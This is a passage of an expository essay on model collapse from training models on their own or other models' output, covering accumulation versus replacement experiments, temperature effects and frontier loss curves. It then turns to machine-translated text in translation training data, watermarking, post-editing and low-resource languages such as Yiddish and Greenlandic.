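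Keisha and colleagues slowed the loss of accuracy by training on passages about religion and testing on questions about religion. Accuracy fell by 0.05 percentage points per generation, compared with 0.84 for general passages, or about 1 point instead of 13 over 15 generations. The result is encouraging for specialised models, but it covers a single subject, and with 100 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 points. The researchers also didn't run a series on human text alone, so some of the decline may come from repeatedly training an instruction-following model on encyclopedia passages. Accuracy fell faster with more synthetic text, though, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

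### How far this applies to deployed systems

These experiments used very small models. Shumailov and colleagues say they could easily have repeated theirs with larger ones but decided against it because of the carbon emissions. The small size may not have exaggerated the deterioration, though. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, used a similar design and found that a model with 350 million parameters deteriorated more than one with 125 million when each learned only from itself. They also divided the same amount of text among several models, which then trained on their pooled output. A single model did best over the first few generations, but over ten generations a group of four had the lowest average perplexity. Both sizes are tiny by commercial standards, so these results can't be extrapolated to commercial models with much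 confidence.

A bigger limitation is that Shumailov and colleagues trained each model on everything its predecessor wrote, without filtering out odd text. A person or program that removed the text about jackrabbits would bring in information from outside the loop, as a radiologist does when correcting a draft. According to Nature Asia's summary of the paper, the researchers think that training on AI-generated data is possible, but that developers must take filtering seriously.

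The assumption that developers discard old data is the least realistic. Schaeffer and colleagues object that nobody deletes the internet after training a model, and that the leading companies already hold large collections of human text from before the internet filled with AI output. The mathematics also depends on this assumption. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) proves that, for the bell curve, collapse occurs unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the old data remain in use.

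*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes how developers also deliberately produce synthetic data to meet the demand for training text. This need not create the loop that Shumailov and colleagues studied. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another and finds that a model can learn entirely from synthetic data without collapsing if its sources are stable. A fixed teacher that learned from human work can train many students, but collapse becomes a risk when each student becomes the next teacher and no other data is added.

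Schaeffer and colleagues think future general-purpose models are unlikely to become useless. In the counting model, the time until only one outcome remains grows with the size of the dataset. They estimate that developers could train trillions of models on the world's public text before noticing the effect. They expect models to lose some rare material, but don't know how much or how fast.

A model that imitates experts is more vulnerable to this kind of loss than a general chatbot, because its archive is smaller and its rare cases matter more. If a hospital retrained its reporting model each year on only the latest year's reports, and most of those were the model's own drafts with light edits, the conditions would be fairly close to those of the *Nature* experiment. The radiologists' edits would be the only filter. If a disease disappeared from the drafts, it would return to the training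 data only if a radiologist recognised it in a patient whose draft didn't mention it.

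## Experiments that kept the original human data

A hospital's reporting model is much more likely to collapse if the hospital retrains it on only the latest year's reports than if it keeps the old ones too. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested how much difference keeping the old data makes by comparing two ways of building the next training set. Under *replacement*, developers discard the earlier data and train on the newest model's output, as in the stricter version of the *Nature* experiment. Under *accumulation*, they keep all the earlier data and add the new output to it.

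### The same loop with and without the old data

The researchers trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of about 470 million tokens of stories at a kindergarten reading level. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size. The researchers trained the next model from scratch, either on that collection alone or on that collection and all the earlier ones.

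Over successive generations, the models got worse at predicting the original kind of story under replacement, but stayed as good or improved under accumulation. A third-generation model trained with the old data wrote a coherent story about a crab that finds a smooth shell. A model of the same size and generation trained without the old data wrote about a special "line of lumber", and by the eighth generation the stories contained made-up words such as "possibilitant".

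Accumulation also gives later models more data to train on, so the researchers repeated the replacement experiment with synthetic datasets that grew just as fast. The models still deteriorated, though more slowly, so the amount of text can't fully explain the result.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the original data kept in this experiment weren't human. This hardly matters for whether a chain of models stays close to its starting point. It matters more for the tails of the distribution, because simple stories written by a chatbot contain little rare material for later models to lose.

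Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tried other kinds of data. With 40,000 three-dimensional shapes of drug-like molecules, most of the damage from replacement occurred in the first synthetic generation, while accumulation kept the error roughly constant over eight generations. A model trained on 200,000 photographs of faces ended up producing practically the same face every time under replacement. Its error also rose under accumulation, but much more slowly. The faces generated under accumulation still differed in major respects such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to have disappeared. That looks like early collapse, even though every training set included the original photographs. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an experiment by Martínez and colleagues in which a different image model, with far less data, deteriorated quickly under accumulation. Nobody has explained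 the discrepancy, which is a concern for specialist archives because many are small.

### Why the error stops growing

Linear regression shows why old data help so much. Suppose the right answer to a case with inputs $x$ is $x \cdot w^*$ plus some random noise, and the model has to estimate the coefficients $w^*$. An estimate from one batch of $T$ cases will be off by a random error $e$. If there are $d$ independent inputs on the same scale and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared size of this error is

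$$V = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}$$

Under replacement, model $n$ learns from answers that model $n-1$ produced, so it inherits that model's error and adds a new error $e_n$: $\hat w_n = \hat w_{n-1} + e_n$. The new errors are independent, so after $n$ generations the expected squared error is $nV$.

Under accumulation, the earlier $n-1$ batches together still give $\hat w_{n-1}$, because the previous model was the best fit to exactly those batches. The new batch on its own would give $\hat w_{n-1} + e_n$. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that every batch has the same inputs, so the new model is simply the average over $n$ batches:

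$$\hat w_n = \frac{(n-1)\,\hat w_{n-1} + (\hat w_{n-1} + e_n)}{n} = \hat w_{n-1} + \frac{e_n}{n}$$

Each new error now counts for only $1/n$ of its size, or $1/n^2$ once squared. The total is

$$V\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{n^2}\right) \le \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,V \approx 1.64\,V$$

however long the chain runs. The table gives the error as a multiple of $V$, including the case where developers discard the old data but generate ever larger synthetic sets. There the error grows like the logarithm of $n$, which is slow but has no limit.

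| Training data for generation $n$ | $n=1$ | $n=10$ | $n=100$ | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest synthetic batch only | 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| Synthetic only, $n$ times as much | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 | none |
| Everything so far | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

By the hundredth generation, only 1% of the training data is original. The original data don't need to be the majority, because most of the synthetic batches come from models that were close to the original data.

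*What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) cites later work by Dey and Donoho that extends the same constant to many other kinds of model. I doubt it holds for every model in practice, because the face generator's error was still rising.

### Training on a fixed budget

Under full accumulation, the training set grows with every generation, and so does the compute needed to train on it. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested an arrangement that needs less compute, in which all the data accumulate but each model trains on a subset of fixed size. They tried it on bell curves, on a more flexible method of estimating distributions, and on fine-tuned language models. With the fixed-size subsets, performance got worse gradually, whereas replacement led to collapse in all three settings and training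 on all the accumulated data kept the models stable.

Vu and colleagues think that the fixed subset is closest to what developers do. Microsoft, for example, trained Phi 1.5 and Phi 2 on the same collections of code, Stack Overflow posts and synthetic textbooks, and added filtered web pages for Phi 2. Developers have published much less about their training data since 2023, so this evidence is getting old. Training sets have also grown. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, according to figures that Gerstgrasser and colleagues cite. Even if Meta had kept every token from the first set, those tokens would make up only about 9% of the later one.

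A fixed budget is hardest on rare cases. Suppose a hospital's original archive has five reports of a rare disease, and each generation adds as many synthetic reports as the archive first held. The hospital trains each model on a random subset the size of the original archive. By the twentieth generation, each original report has a 1 in 20 chance of selection, and the chance that the subset omits all five is

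$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

The hospital could avoid this by always including the rare original reports. But it would have to know which reports are original and which of those are rare, so it would have to keep the dates, draft logs and diagnoses along with the text.

### How much new human work is enough

None of these chains received new human data after the start. Other researchers have asked how much new human data a chain needs in each generation, and their findings are less encouraging.

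Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) compared training loops that used only synthetic data, loops that added synthetic data to a fixed real dataset, and loops that received new real data each round. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out that in almost all of these experiments, the synthetic data came only from the most recent model and didn't accumulate. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* reports that models typically collapse within a few generations when each round includes too little fresh data.

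*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which all the data accumulate. According to earlier work it builds on, such a loop very probably still degenerates in the long run without new human data. This seems to contradict the regression result because the two analyses assume different kinds of error. In the regression, errors are random and point in all directions. Marchi and colleagues allow for *temperature*, a setting that makes a model favour its likelier outputs when set below 1, and its effect always points the same way.

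In the earlier example of a hundred similar films, radiologists wrote "no fracture" in 90 cases and "possible hairline fracture" in ten. A model that has learned this split perfectly, and that chooses between the two readings at a temperature of 0.5, squares each probability and rescales them. It writes "possible hairline fracture" in only 1.2% of its reports. The next model learns from data in which that reading is already rarer, and sampling at the same temperature makes it rarer still.

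The long-run behaviour of the loop follows the equation

$$\dot\theta = \big(\tau(\theta)-\theta\big) + \mu\,(\theta_0-\theta) + \varepsilon$$

Here $\theta$ is the mix of outcomes that the model has learned, $\tau(\theta)$ is the mix it writes at its temperature, and $\theta_0$ is the human mix. The ratio $\mu$ is the number of new human items for each synthetic one, and $\varepsilon$ stands for training error. The first bracket pulls the model towards its own exaggerated output and the second pulls it back towards people. With no training error, and starting from the radiologists' split, the example settles here:

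| New human reports per synthetic report | Share of the minority reading in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.9% |
| 1 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 9.2% |
| Human reports only | 10% |

In this example, no threshold of human data makes the loop safe. More human data preserves more of the minority reading, and somebody has to decide how much of that reading can be lost. Even at a temperature of 0.3, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that accumulation prevented any rise in the language models' loss. Perhaps the bias was small over so few generations, or the larger training sets made up for it.

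The new contribution of Marchi and colleagues is a better way to measure distance from the human mix. Their predecessors' guarantee used ordinary (Euclidean) distance, which is misleading when there are many possible outcomes. Imagine two authors with vocabularies of 25,000 words each, who use all their own words equally often and have no word in common. The Euclidean distance between their word frequencies is only

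$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{50{,}000}} \approx 0.009$$

A model guaranteed to stay within 0.01 of human writing could therefore still get every word wrong. The Fisher–Rao distance, $\arccos\sum_i\sqrt{\theta_i\vartheta_i}$, takes its largest value, $\pi/2$, whenever two distributions don't overlap.

The Fisher–Rao measure raises the human data requirement. For the guaranteed error to shrink like $1/n$ as the number of possible outcomes $n$ grows, the Fisher–Rao analysis suggests a human-to-synthetic ratio that grows slightly faster than $n^{5/2}$, compared with $n$ in the Euclidean analysis.

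These conditions are sufficient, but very demanding. If the rarest outcome has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the temperature is 1, the theorem applies only when there are more than two million human items for each synthetic item. No developer could use that ratio as a practical guide. A loop with far less human data may still work well, but this theorem doesn't cover it.

*Strong Model Collapse*, by Dohmatob and colleagues, makes the most pessimistic claim, that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. A short calculation shows how this can be true even when the effect is small. Suppose a share $p$ of the training data comes from a model whose coefficients differ from the true ones, $w^*$, by $b$, and the rest comes from people. With unlimited data, regression on the mixture converges to $w^* + pb$, and its squared error is $p^2\lVert b\rVert^2$. If 1% of the data are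 synthetic, that is one ten-thousandth of the faulty model's own squared error. Adding more data in the same proportions never removes this error, whereas the error from purely human data would shrink towards zero. This limit matters to a developer who pays for ever larger datasets, but most users would never notice it.

### What each paper counts as collapse

The disagreement is partly about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term when the error grows without limit. Alemohammad and colleagues also apply it when the distance from the original data grows and then levels off. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* uses it when a model's error is much larger than that of a model trained on the same amount of natural data.

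These definitions lead to different conclusions about the accumulating regression at generation 100. Its error is $1.63V$ and will never exceed $1.64V$, so by the standard of Gerstgrasser and colleagues it has not collapsed. But a hundred batches of human data would have brought the error down to about $V/100$, so by the standard of natural data its error is over 160 times too high.

Schaeffer and colleagues rightly complain about the eight definitions in the literature, since a headline about collapse means little to readers who don't know which definition it uses. The bounded error is good news for a hospital that wants to keep what its present model can do, but the comparison with natural data is more relevant to a hospital that hoped to improve its model with many machine-written reports. In the regression, the 99 synthetic batches used considerable resources and made the model slightly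 worse. Neither measure of average error would show that the glasses had disappeared from the faces.

### Models that learn from one another

Public text comes from many models, so a new model will usually learn from its competitors' output as well as its predecessor's. Vu and colleagues cite an estimate that AI generates up to 40% of the content on popular sites such as Quora. They analyse several developers who each start with shared public data and some private data. In every later round, each developer trains on a mixture of its original data and output from all the models.

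At first, each model's estimate depends only on its own developer's data. After some rounds, it becomes a weighted combination of the estimates that each developer's data would have produced. If one hospital has never seen a tropical disease and another often has, the first hospital's model can learn something about it from published reports written by the second hospital's model. Vu and colleagues prove that a bias caused by such a gap can disappear entirely under some conditions, without anyone sharing private records.

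The same mixing makes the models more alike. This is a problem if hospitals use a second model to check the first, because the second is then more likely to miss the same tumours.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* represents a network of models as a graph, with an arrow from each model to those that learn from it. A model can avoid collapse even if it is several steps away from a stable source, such as natural data or a fixed teacher. But a stable source isn't enough if the model also learns from a bad one. In the paper's illustration, one model learns only from itself and collapses. A neighbour that learns from both this model and a stable source collapses too, because the self-taught model's errors keep growing and being passed on. A hospital that buys synthetic reports to supplement its own should therefore ask what the supplier's model learns from.

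### Loss curves from frontier models

If recursive training were badly damaging the largest models, they would probably be getting worse at predicting text. Two leading developers published relevant figures in late 2026.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the log-perplexity, or average penalty per token, of OpenAI's base models, the versions before reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses these figures for METR, which evaluates AI models. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out data from OpenAI's codebase. From 2022 to early 2026, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year in the first period and has fallen by about 14% a year in the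 second. Anthropic's loss has been falling too, according to a curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in reply.

This is hard to reconcile with a general collapse. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the OpenAI curve as evidence that pre-training has not plateaued, but would like to see it plotted against the computing power used in training. Without that plot, outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from better data. More computing power could in principle hide some damage from worse data.

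Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the score hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He attributes this to OpenAI making its progress in later stages of training, which seems more likely than a shortage of human text. He also notes that the test set is small, and mentions a concern that the scores may not be adjusted for a change, after GPT-4, in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. Toby Ord, a philosopher, worries that the sudden bend in the curve is an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

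If models wrote much of the test code, part of the improvement may only reflect that newer models are better at predicting other models' output. Keisha and colleagues' small models kept predicting their own writing well while getting worse at predicting real text. Even if OpenAI's engineers wrote every line, the loss of rare material would barely change an average over code.

### What an archive can't contain

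Text from before 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, is especially valuable because its date alone is good evidence that no chatbot wrote it. Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages) and Wikipedia both contain a lot of it. The accumulation results suggest that keeping such collections and including them in every generation's training data is an easy way to reduce the risk that models get worse.

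However, all those results assume that the correct answers do not change over time. The coefficients $w^*$ are constant in the regression, and Marchi and colleagues draw their human data from a fixed distribution. An archive from 2021 can keep a model close to the practice of 2021, but the model may still be wrong where correct practice has since changed.

Old data can even make a model less accurate when expert practice changes. Suppose a hospital changes its rule for when a small lung nodule needs a follow-up scan, and has ten years of reports under the old rule and one year under the new. If the input doesn't show which rule applied, the best imitator reproduces the mixture and follows the old rule in about ten cases out of eleven. After nine more years of new reports, it would still follow the old rule half the time.

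The hospital can fix this by adding dates to the input or by removing the outdated recommendations, if somebody knows which ones they are. It also needs radiologists to write reports under the new rule. If they do this by editing drafts from a model that learned the old rule, every recommendation they forget to change will enter the archive with a recent date and a radiologist's signature.

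## Machine translation trained on pages that machines had translated

Machine translation had this problem more than a decade before ChatGPT. Translation systems learn from *parallel text*, the same text in two languages, and imitate the experts who translated it. The European Parliament and other official bodies publish large amounts of parallel text, but only in some languages. For the rest, developers search the web for pages that look like translations of each other. Free translation services have been online since 1997, so machines translated some of those pages.

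### Google's watermark

Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011), in *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*, checked how common machine-translated pages were in the parallel text that Google had collected. They searched each page's code for plug-ins that translate a site automatically. Among documents paired with English, pages with these plug-ins supplied 50.6% of the Tagalog content, 44.5% of the Hindi and 41.9% of the Galician, the three highest figures. These are shares of Google's parallel text, not of everything on the web in those languages, and the search missed machine translation pasted into ordinary pages.

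A system trained on these pages would learn the mistakes of earlier systems, perhaps including its own. The researchers therefore designed a watermark that would let Google recognise its translations when it came across them again. It relies on the fact that most sentences have several acceptable translations:

1. The system produces up to 100 candidate translations of a sentence.
2. It divides each candidate into overlapping sequences of three to five words and puts each sequence through a *hash function*, a secret rule that turns any text into an arbitrary-looking string of 0s and 1s.
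3. It picks a candidate that has an unusually high number of 1s but is almost as good as the best one.
4. When Google later finds a document on the web, it hashes the word sequences in the same way and counts the 1s.

Ordinary text should have about as many 1s as 0s. If a document yields $n$ digits, of which $x$ are 1s, the probability that ordinary text would have at least as many is

$$P(X \ge x) = \sum_{i=x}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{n}$$

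If this probability is below 5%, Google treats the document as its own work and leaves it out of the training data. The test needs a reasonable amount of text. Suppose the watermark raises the share of 1s to 55%. A passage with 100 digits would then have about 55, and ordinary text has at least that many 18% of the time. A document with 1,000 digits would have about 550, and fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary documents of that length would have at least that many by chance.

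The length of the sequences is a compromise. If the system hashed whole sentences, changing one word would scramble all the digits for that sentence. If it hashed single words, every "the" would contribute the same digits, and ordinary documents would often fail the test just because they contain many common words.

To measure the quality lost by choosing slightly worse translations, the researchers used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's word sequences match those of a human translation. They considered a loss of 0.2 points acceptable. At that loss, the test detected 77% of the watermarked French text and wrongly flagged between about 4% and 8% of ordinary text as watermarked, depending on the language. They expected the watermark to survive light editing but didn't report a test on edited translations.

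According to The Register's *Google admits 'garbage in, garbage out' translation problem*, Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, said in 2014 that the company had retired a scheme for fingerprinting translations because it was not effective. His description matches the 2011 watermark, although the article doesn't mention the paper. A watermark identifies only the output of the company that adds it, and only from the day it starts doing so. Google was instead judging the quality of whole sites and keeping translations from those that looked good. Norvig thought the contamination was "not a big problem yet".

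### How much machine text does harm

Simard (2014), in *Clean Data for Training Statistical MT*, tested whether developers needed to worry about machine translations in their training data. He used three collections of human translations: European Parliament debates from English to French, documents about medicines from French to English, and a Chinese-English collection. For each, he first trained a small system on human translations alone. He then added up to eight times as much new material, in which machine translations made up 0%, 5%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the text. Each document, or block of 50 sentences, was translated entirely by humans or entirely by machine, as it would be on the web.

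Adding more human translations improved all three systems, and the improvement was almost as large when 5% of the added text was machine-translated. For the parliamentary debates, the additions neither helped nor hurt at about 50% machine text, and at 100% they made the system worse than it had been with its small human collection. For the medical system, the additions stopped helping at somewhat more than 50%, and they also made it worse at 100%. The Chinese-English system improved at every level, including 100%.

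Simard's explanation is that machine text helps a system that translates worse than the machine that wrote it. The small Chinese-English system scored 14.0 on BLEU, while the machine that supplied the extra translations scored 19.7. Simard tested the explanation by varying how much human text the parliamentary system started with. On parliamentary text, the supplying machine scored 26.1. A system that started with 12,500 human sentence pairs scored 22.4, and machine text always improved it. A system that started with 200,000 pairs scored 29.5, and machine text only made it worse. With 50,000 pairs, the system lost a point at first and regained it as the machine text increased.

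The languages with the most contaminated web pages tend to have the weakest translation systems, so by this reasoning those systems could gain the most from machine text. A new Tagalog system might well have benefited from the plug-in pages that worried Google. But the benefit is limited. With enough machine text, all of Simard's medical systems scored almost the same as the machine that had produced the text, however much human text they had started with.

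The machine text also drew on other people's work. The system that produced the French and English translations had learned from more than 500 million words of Canadian government text in each language, and the smaller systems gained some of that knowledge by learning from its translations. It was in effect a fixed teacher. Simard trained only one generation and always kept the original human text, so these experiments don't show what happens when each system learns from the one before.

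BLEU scores also didn't reflect some changes that would matter to a professional, even if a reader who wants the gist might not mind them. After training on machine text, the medical system replaced the official terms "side effects" and "package leaflet" with "adverse effects" and "notice". In one sentence, "average neutrophil count" became "average rate of neutrophils". A drug company would probably object to such changes. In the parliamentary debates, the scores didn't reflect some improvements. The original system had left the word "randomness" in English, and the one trained with extra machine text used a French equivalent.

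Simard, who knew which text was machine-translated, then removed all of it. This made almost no difference when machine text was less than 20% of the added material. He concluded that a developer who only wanted better overall quality probably shouldn't spend much on building a detector. That was reasonable advice for English and French, but Google had found shares more than twice as high in Tagalog, Hindi and Galician.

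It also matters which half of a sentence pair comes from a machine. In Simard's experiments, it was the half that the system was learning to write. Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Way (2019), in *Lost in Translation*, tested the other arrangement, known as *back-translation*. They translated French text into English by machine, then trained new systems to translate that English back into the original French. A Transformer, the design behind today's language models, scored 36.3 on BLEU, compared with 36.0 when both halves were original. The variety of its French vocabulary didn't fall either. Developers often use back-translation deliberately when they have little parallel text, and it is fairly safe because the system still learns to write from human text.

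### Machine translation on the web since then

A plug-in can translate a page into twenty languages as easily as into one, whereas a human translator charges for each. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, used this difference to look for machine translation without inspecting each page's code. They assembled 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, each with a translation elsewhere on the web, and counted how many languages each sentence appeared in.

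Of the sentences in the collection, 57.1% existed in at least three languages. The collection contains only sentences with translations, so this figure is not the share of the web that machines have translated. In the web crawls behind the collection, only 9.4% of English sentences and 17.5% of French ones had any translation. People also translated some of the sentences that exist in three or more languages.

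Evidence of machine translation is stronger for sentences that appear in many languages. An automatic quality score averaged 74.5 for sentences that appeared in two languages and 68.3 for those in eight or more. In the ten languages with the least text, the average sentence appeared in 8.6 languages, compared with 4.0 in the ten with the most. Thompson and colleagues infer that a large part of all web text in the smaller languages is machine translated. Their crawls date from 2017 to 2020, so chatbots did not produce these translations.

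The subjects of these pages are also skewed. Linguists sorted 10,000 of the English sentences by topic and classed 22.5% of those that appeared in two languages as conversation and opinion, compared with 40.1% of those that appeared in eight or more. When the researchers looked up a sample of these sentences, most came from articles that had taken little effort or expertise to write, such as tips for new boat owners or advice on deciding to be happy. Somebody had apparently written them in English to earn advertising money and then translated them into as many languages as possible. Even with better translation, a model of a small language could therefore learn a lot about American self-help and very little about what the language's speakers normally discuss.

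The tools for finding parallel text can make the problem worse by favoring machine translations. LASER, the program that matched the sentences in this collection, scores how similar two sentences are in meaning. Thompson and colleagues found that it scored machine translations as closer to the original than human ones, by about 2.8 percentage points on average. A developer who keeps only the best-scoring pairs may discard human translations because they are less literal. The same bias could have inflated the amount of machine text in this collection.

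More recent audits cover single languages in detail. In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) examined the Yiddish part of mC4, a widely used collection of web text. They found that 42.2% of the pages came from known Yiddish sources. At least 29.8% appeared to be machine translations, and another 21.9% were in Hebrew, which uses the same alphabet.

Katz and colleagues then built their own collection of about 915 million words. Nearly 80% of it came from some 12,000 digitised books, most of them from the last hundred years. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model further on this collection, and it did better on Yiddish tasks than other open models of similar size. It also wrote more natural Yiddish, whereas the general models' Yiddish tended to be too German. The result shows how valuable an old archive can be to a language with a small presence online, but it doesn't isolate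 the harm from machine translation, because the new model had much more Yiddish to learn from as well as cleaner text.

Slovak has about five million speakers and far more web text than Yiddish. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, used an AI agent to look for defects in 26.5 million Slovak documents from FineWeb2, another large collection of web text. The biggest defect was a network of machine-generated pages that the collection's filters had let through. The network made up 5.3% of the documents and 12.3% of the words. It hardly existed before 2022, but it supplied 38.7% of the Slovak documents in one crawl from early 2023.

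The agent also reported a group of sites that it suspected of being machine translations, which held 0.28% of the documents. A native speaker who read 14 of these documents without knowing where they came from found only one defective. The speaker judged only whether the text was usable Slovak, so the result doesn't show whether the agent was wrong or the translations were good enough to pass.

Good machine translations are also hard for software to detect. Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, tested whether three leading models of 2025 could distinguish human from machine translations. For sentences in English, the models recognised between 14% and 30% of the machine translations, and they also wrongly flagged many human translations. Claude Opus 4 flagged 23% of the machine translations of European Union legislation and 26% of the human ones,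 so using it to filter them would have worked no better than deleting sentences at random. The models did better in Spanish, recognising 56% to 60% of machine translations.

Classifiers trained specifically to detect machine translation were accurate when the translation systems and kinds of text in the test were familiar. They missed many more machine translations when either was new, although giving them several sentences at a time helped. The language models detected poor translations more reliably than good ones. Filters like these can therefore remove the worst pages from a training set, but they will leave in much of the fluent machine text.

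Some developers want machine-translated text in their training data. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a collection of about a trillion tokens, machine-translated into 36 languages to train language models. It cites studies of Basque and Indian languages in which models trained on machine-translated text were competitive on standard tests with models trained on original text. Studies of Arabic, Indonesian and Tamil found that models trained on translated text had linguistic or cultural gaps. Both findings are plausible, since a translated encyclopedia can teach a model facts in Basque but will contain few of the jokes, idioms and local news that Basque speakers write themselves.

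### Translators who start from a machine's draft

Websites that translate their pages with plug-ins don't use a translator. In much of the translation industry, translators now correct a machine's draft, which is called *post-editing*. The client may ask for a light edit that makes the text acceptable or a full one that brings it up to the usual standard.

Post-editing works well by the usual measure of quality, the number of errors. *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) cites several studies in which post-edited translations had no more errors than unaided ones, and sometimes fewer. Readers don't consistently prefer unaided work either. In a survey of Spanish-speaking immigrants in Canada, 49% chose post-edited versions of library information and 42% chose versions that people had translated from scratch. Post-editing is also faster, so most clients have little reason to pay for anything else.

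The drafts leave traces, though, because machines use fewer different words than people do. Vanmassenhove and colleagues compared translations of about 500,000 sentences of European Parliament proceedings. In French, the human translators used 5.7 different words for every 1,000 words of text, an older statistical system used 4.8, and a Transformer used only 2.6. The Transformer still scored higher on BLEU than the statistical system, so BLEU evidently didn't penalise the smaller vocabulary. The researchers had turned off a standard feature that lets neural systems build rare words from smaller pieces, which probably exaggerated the difference.

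Toral looked for such traces in post-edited text, using six sets of translations between various languages. In all six, vocabulary was most varied in the unaided human translations, less varied in the post-edited ones and least varied in the raw machine output. The post-edited text had 1.2% to 4.8% less variety than the unaided text, and the difference was statistically significant in five of the six sets.

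Post-edited text also stayed closer to the source. Toral compared sequences of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech with those typical of each language, and found more of the source language's patterns in post-edited translations than in unaided ones. In most of the sets, post-edited sentences were closer in length to the originals.

Some of these comparisons are imperfect. In one collection, volunteers did the unaided translations and professionals did the post-editing. In another, the unaided translators worked from a Czech original, while the machines worked from a translation of it. The cleanest comparison uses 1,000 sentences of Chinese news, with professionals doing both the unaided translation and the post-editing. It shows the largest loss of vocabulary, 4.8%, and the post-edited translations' difference in length from the source was 9.9% smaller than that of the unaided ones.

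Later research on literary translation supports the same conclusion. *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (2026) counted words associated with emotions in human translations, machine drafts and post-edited drafts. Editing generally restored some of the emotional vocabulary that the human translations contained and the machine drafts lacked.

These losses are small, and a client would probably not notice them in a single document. They matter more if the text returns to a training set, which can easily happen through a *translation memory*, a database that stores approved translations with their source sentences for reuse. Simard notes that training data for translation systems often come from these memories. When a translator corrects a machine translation, the result enters the memory as approved work. Unless the entry also records that a machine wrote the first version,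 a developer will mistake it for new expert work.

The next system then learns from slightly plainer text and may produce slightly plainer drafts. Toral measured only one round, not whether the loss builds up over several. Translation memories usually contain years of older work, which should limit the damage. Translators could also edit more heavily as the drafts get plainer, although deadlines make that less likely.

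Replacing the human editor with another model doesn't look like a good solution. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) compared how people and language models revise human drafts. People changed 52.2% of the segments and were slightly more likely to change those that followed the source too literally. The models rewrote 87% to 99% of the segments and were more likely to rewrite the freer ones, which make human translation valuable as training data.

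As with radiologists, the number of translators is a poor guide to how much work is still done without machine help. Faster work could mean fewer translators, or demand could grow enough to keep them all employed, but either way a smaller share of translations is written from scratch. To estimate that share, a developer would have to ask agencies and clients how many of their translations begin with a machine draft.

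Post-editing also affects the translations that developers use for testing. No program can prove that a translation is right, so developers compare a system's output with a human *reference translation*, or score it with a model trained on people's ratings. Yemanberhan and colleagues warn that published references mix the work of professionals, students and crowd workers, who translate differently, with post-edited text, which has features of its own. Some of the European Union translations in their own experiment may also have begun as machine drafts, in which case a detector that flagged them wasn't entirely wrong.

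A reference translation that resembles machine output will favour systems that write the same way. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) simulated this by using a GPT model to process a translation benchmark made of sentences from Wikipedia. Most translation systems scored higher on the processed version than on the original, and some overtook systems that had ranked above them. The experiment shows what could happen if AI-written text got into a benchmark, but it doesn't show that this has already happened.

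Small languages have fewer alternatives to machine-translated text. Several existing Yiddish tests are automatic translations from English, so Katz and colleagues made a new one from articles and literature by native Yiddish writers. Its 5,287 sentence pairs include English translations by scholars and professional translators. A developer working on a language without such publications would have to commission the translations.

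### Greenlandic Wikipedia

Wikipedia has unusual influence on language models because developers consider it reliable. Thompson and colleagues note that they typically show a model high-quality sources such as books and Wikipedia articles several times during training. In a language with little other text online, a bad Wikipedia could therefore do more harm than the same number of bad pages elsewhere. (Yiddish is fortunate here. Its Wikipedia supplied only 0.3% of the words in Katz and colleagues' collection, because there were so many books.)

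Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, and its Wikipedia existed for more than two decades. In September 2025, the committee that oversees Wikipedia's language editions decided to close it. According to the committee's reasons, reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, the edition had never had a working community. Only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in the previous two decades, and it had hardly grown in the previous five years. Most articles were short or unintelligible.

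Contributors had produced some of the articles with machine translation, first using experimental Greenlandic programs and later tools such as Google Translate, and the results were often nonsense. The edition's one active administrator, who had studied Greenlandic academically, monitored such text and deleted it. The committee decided that this wasn't enough to protect the language and that the remaining content should move to the Incubator, where new Wikipedia editions are developed.

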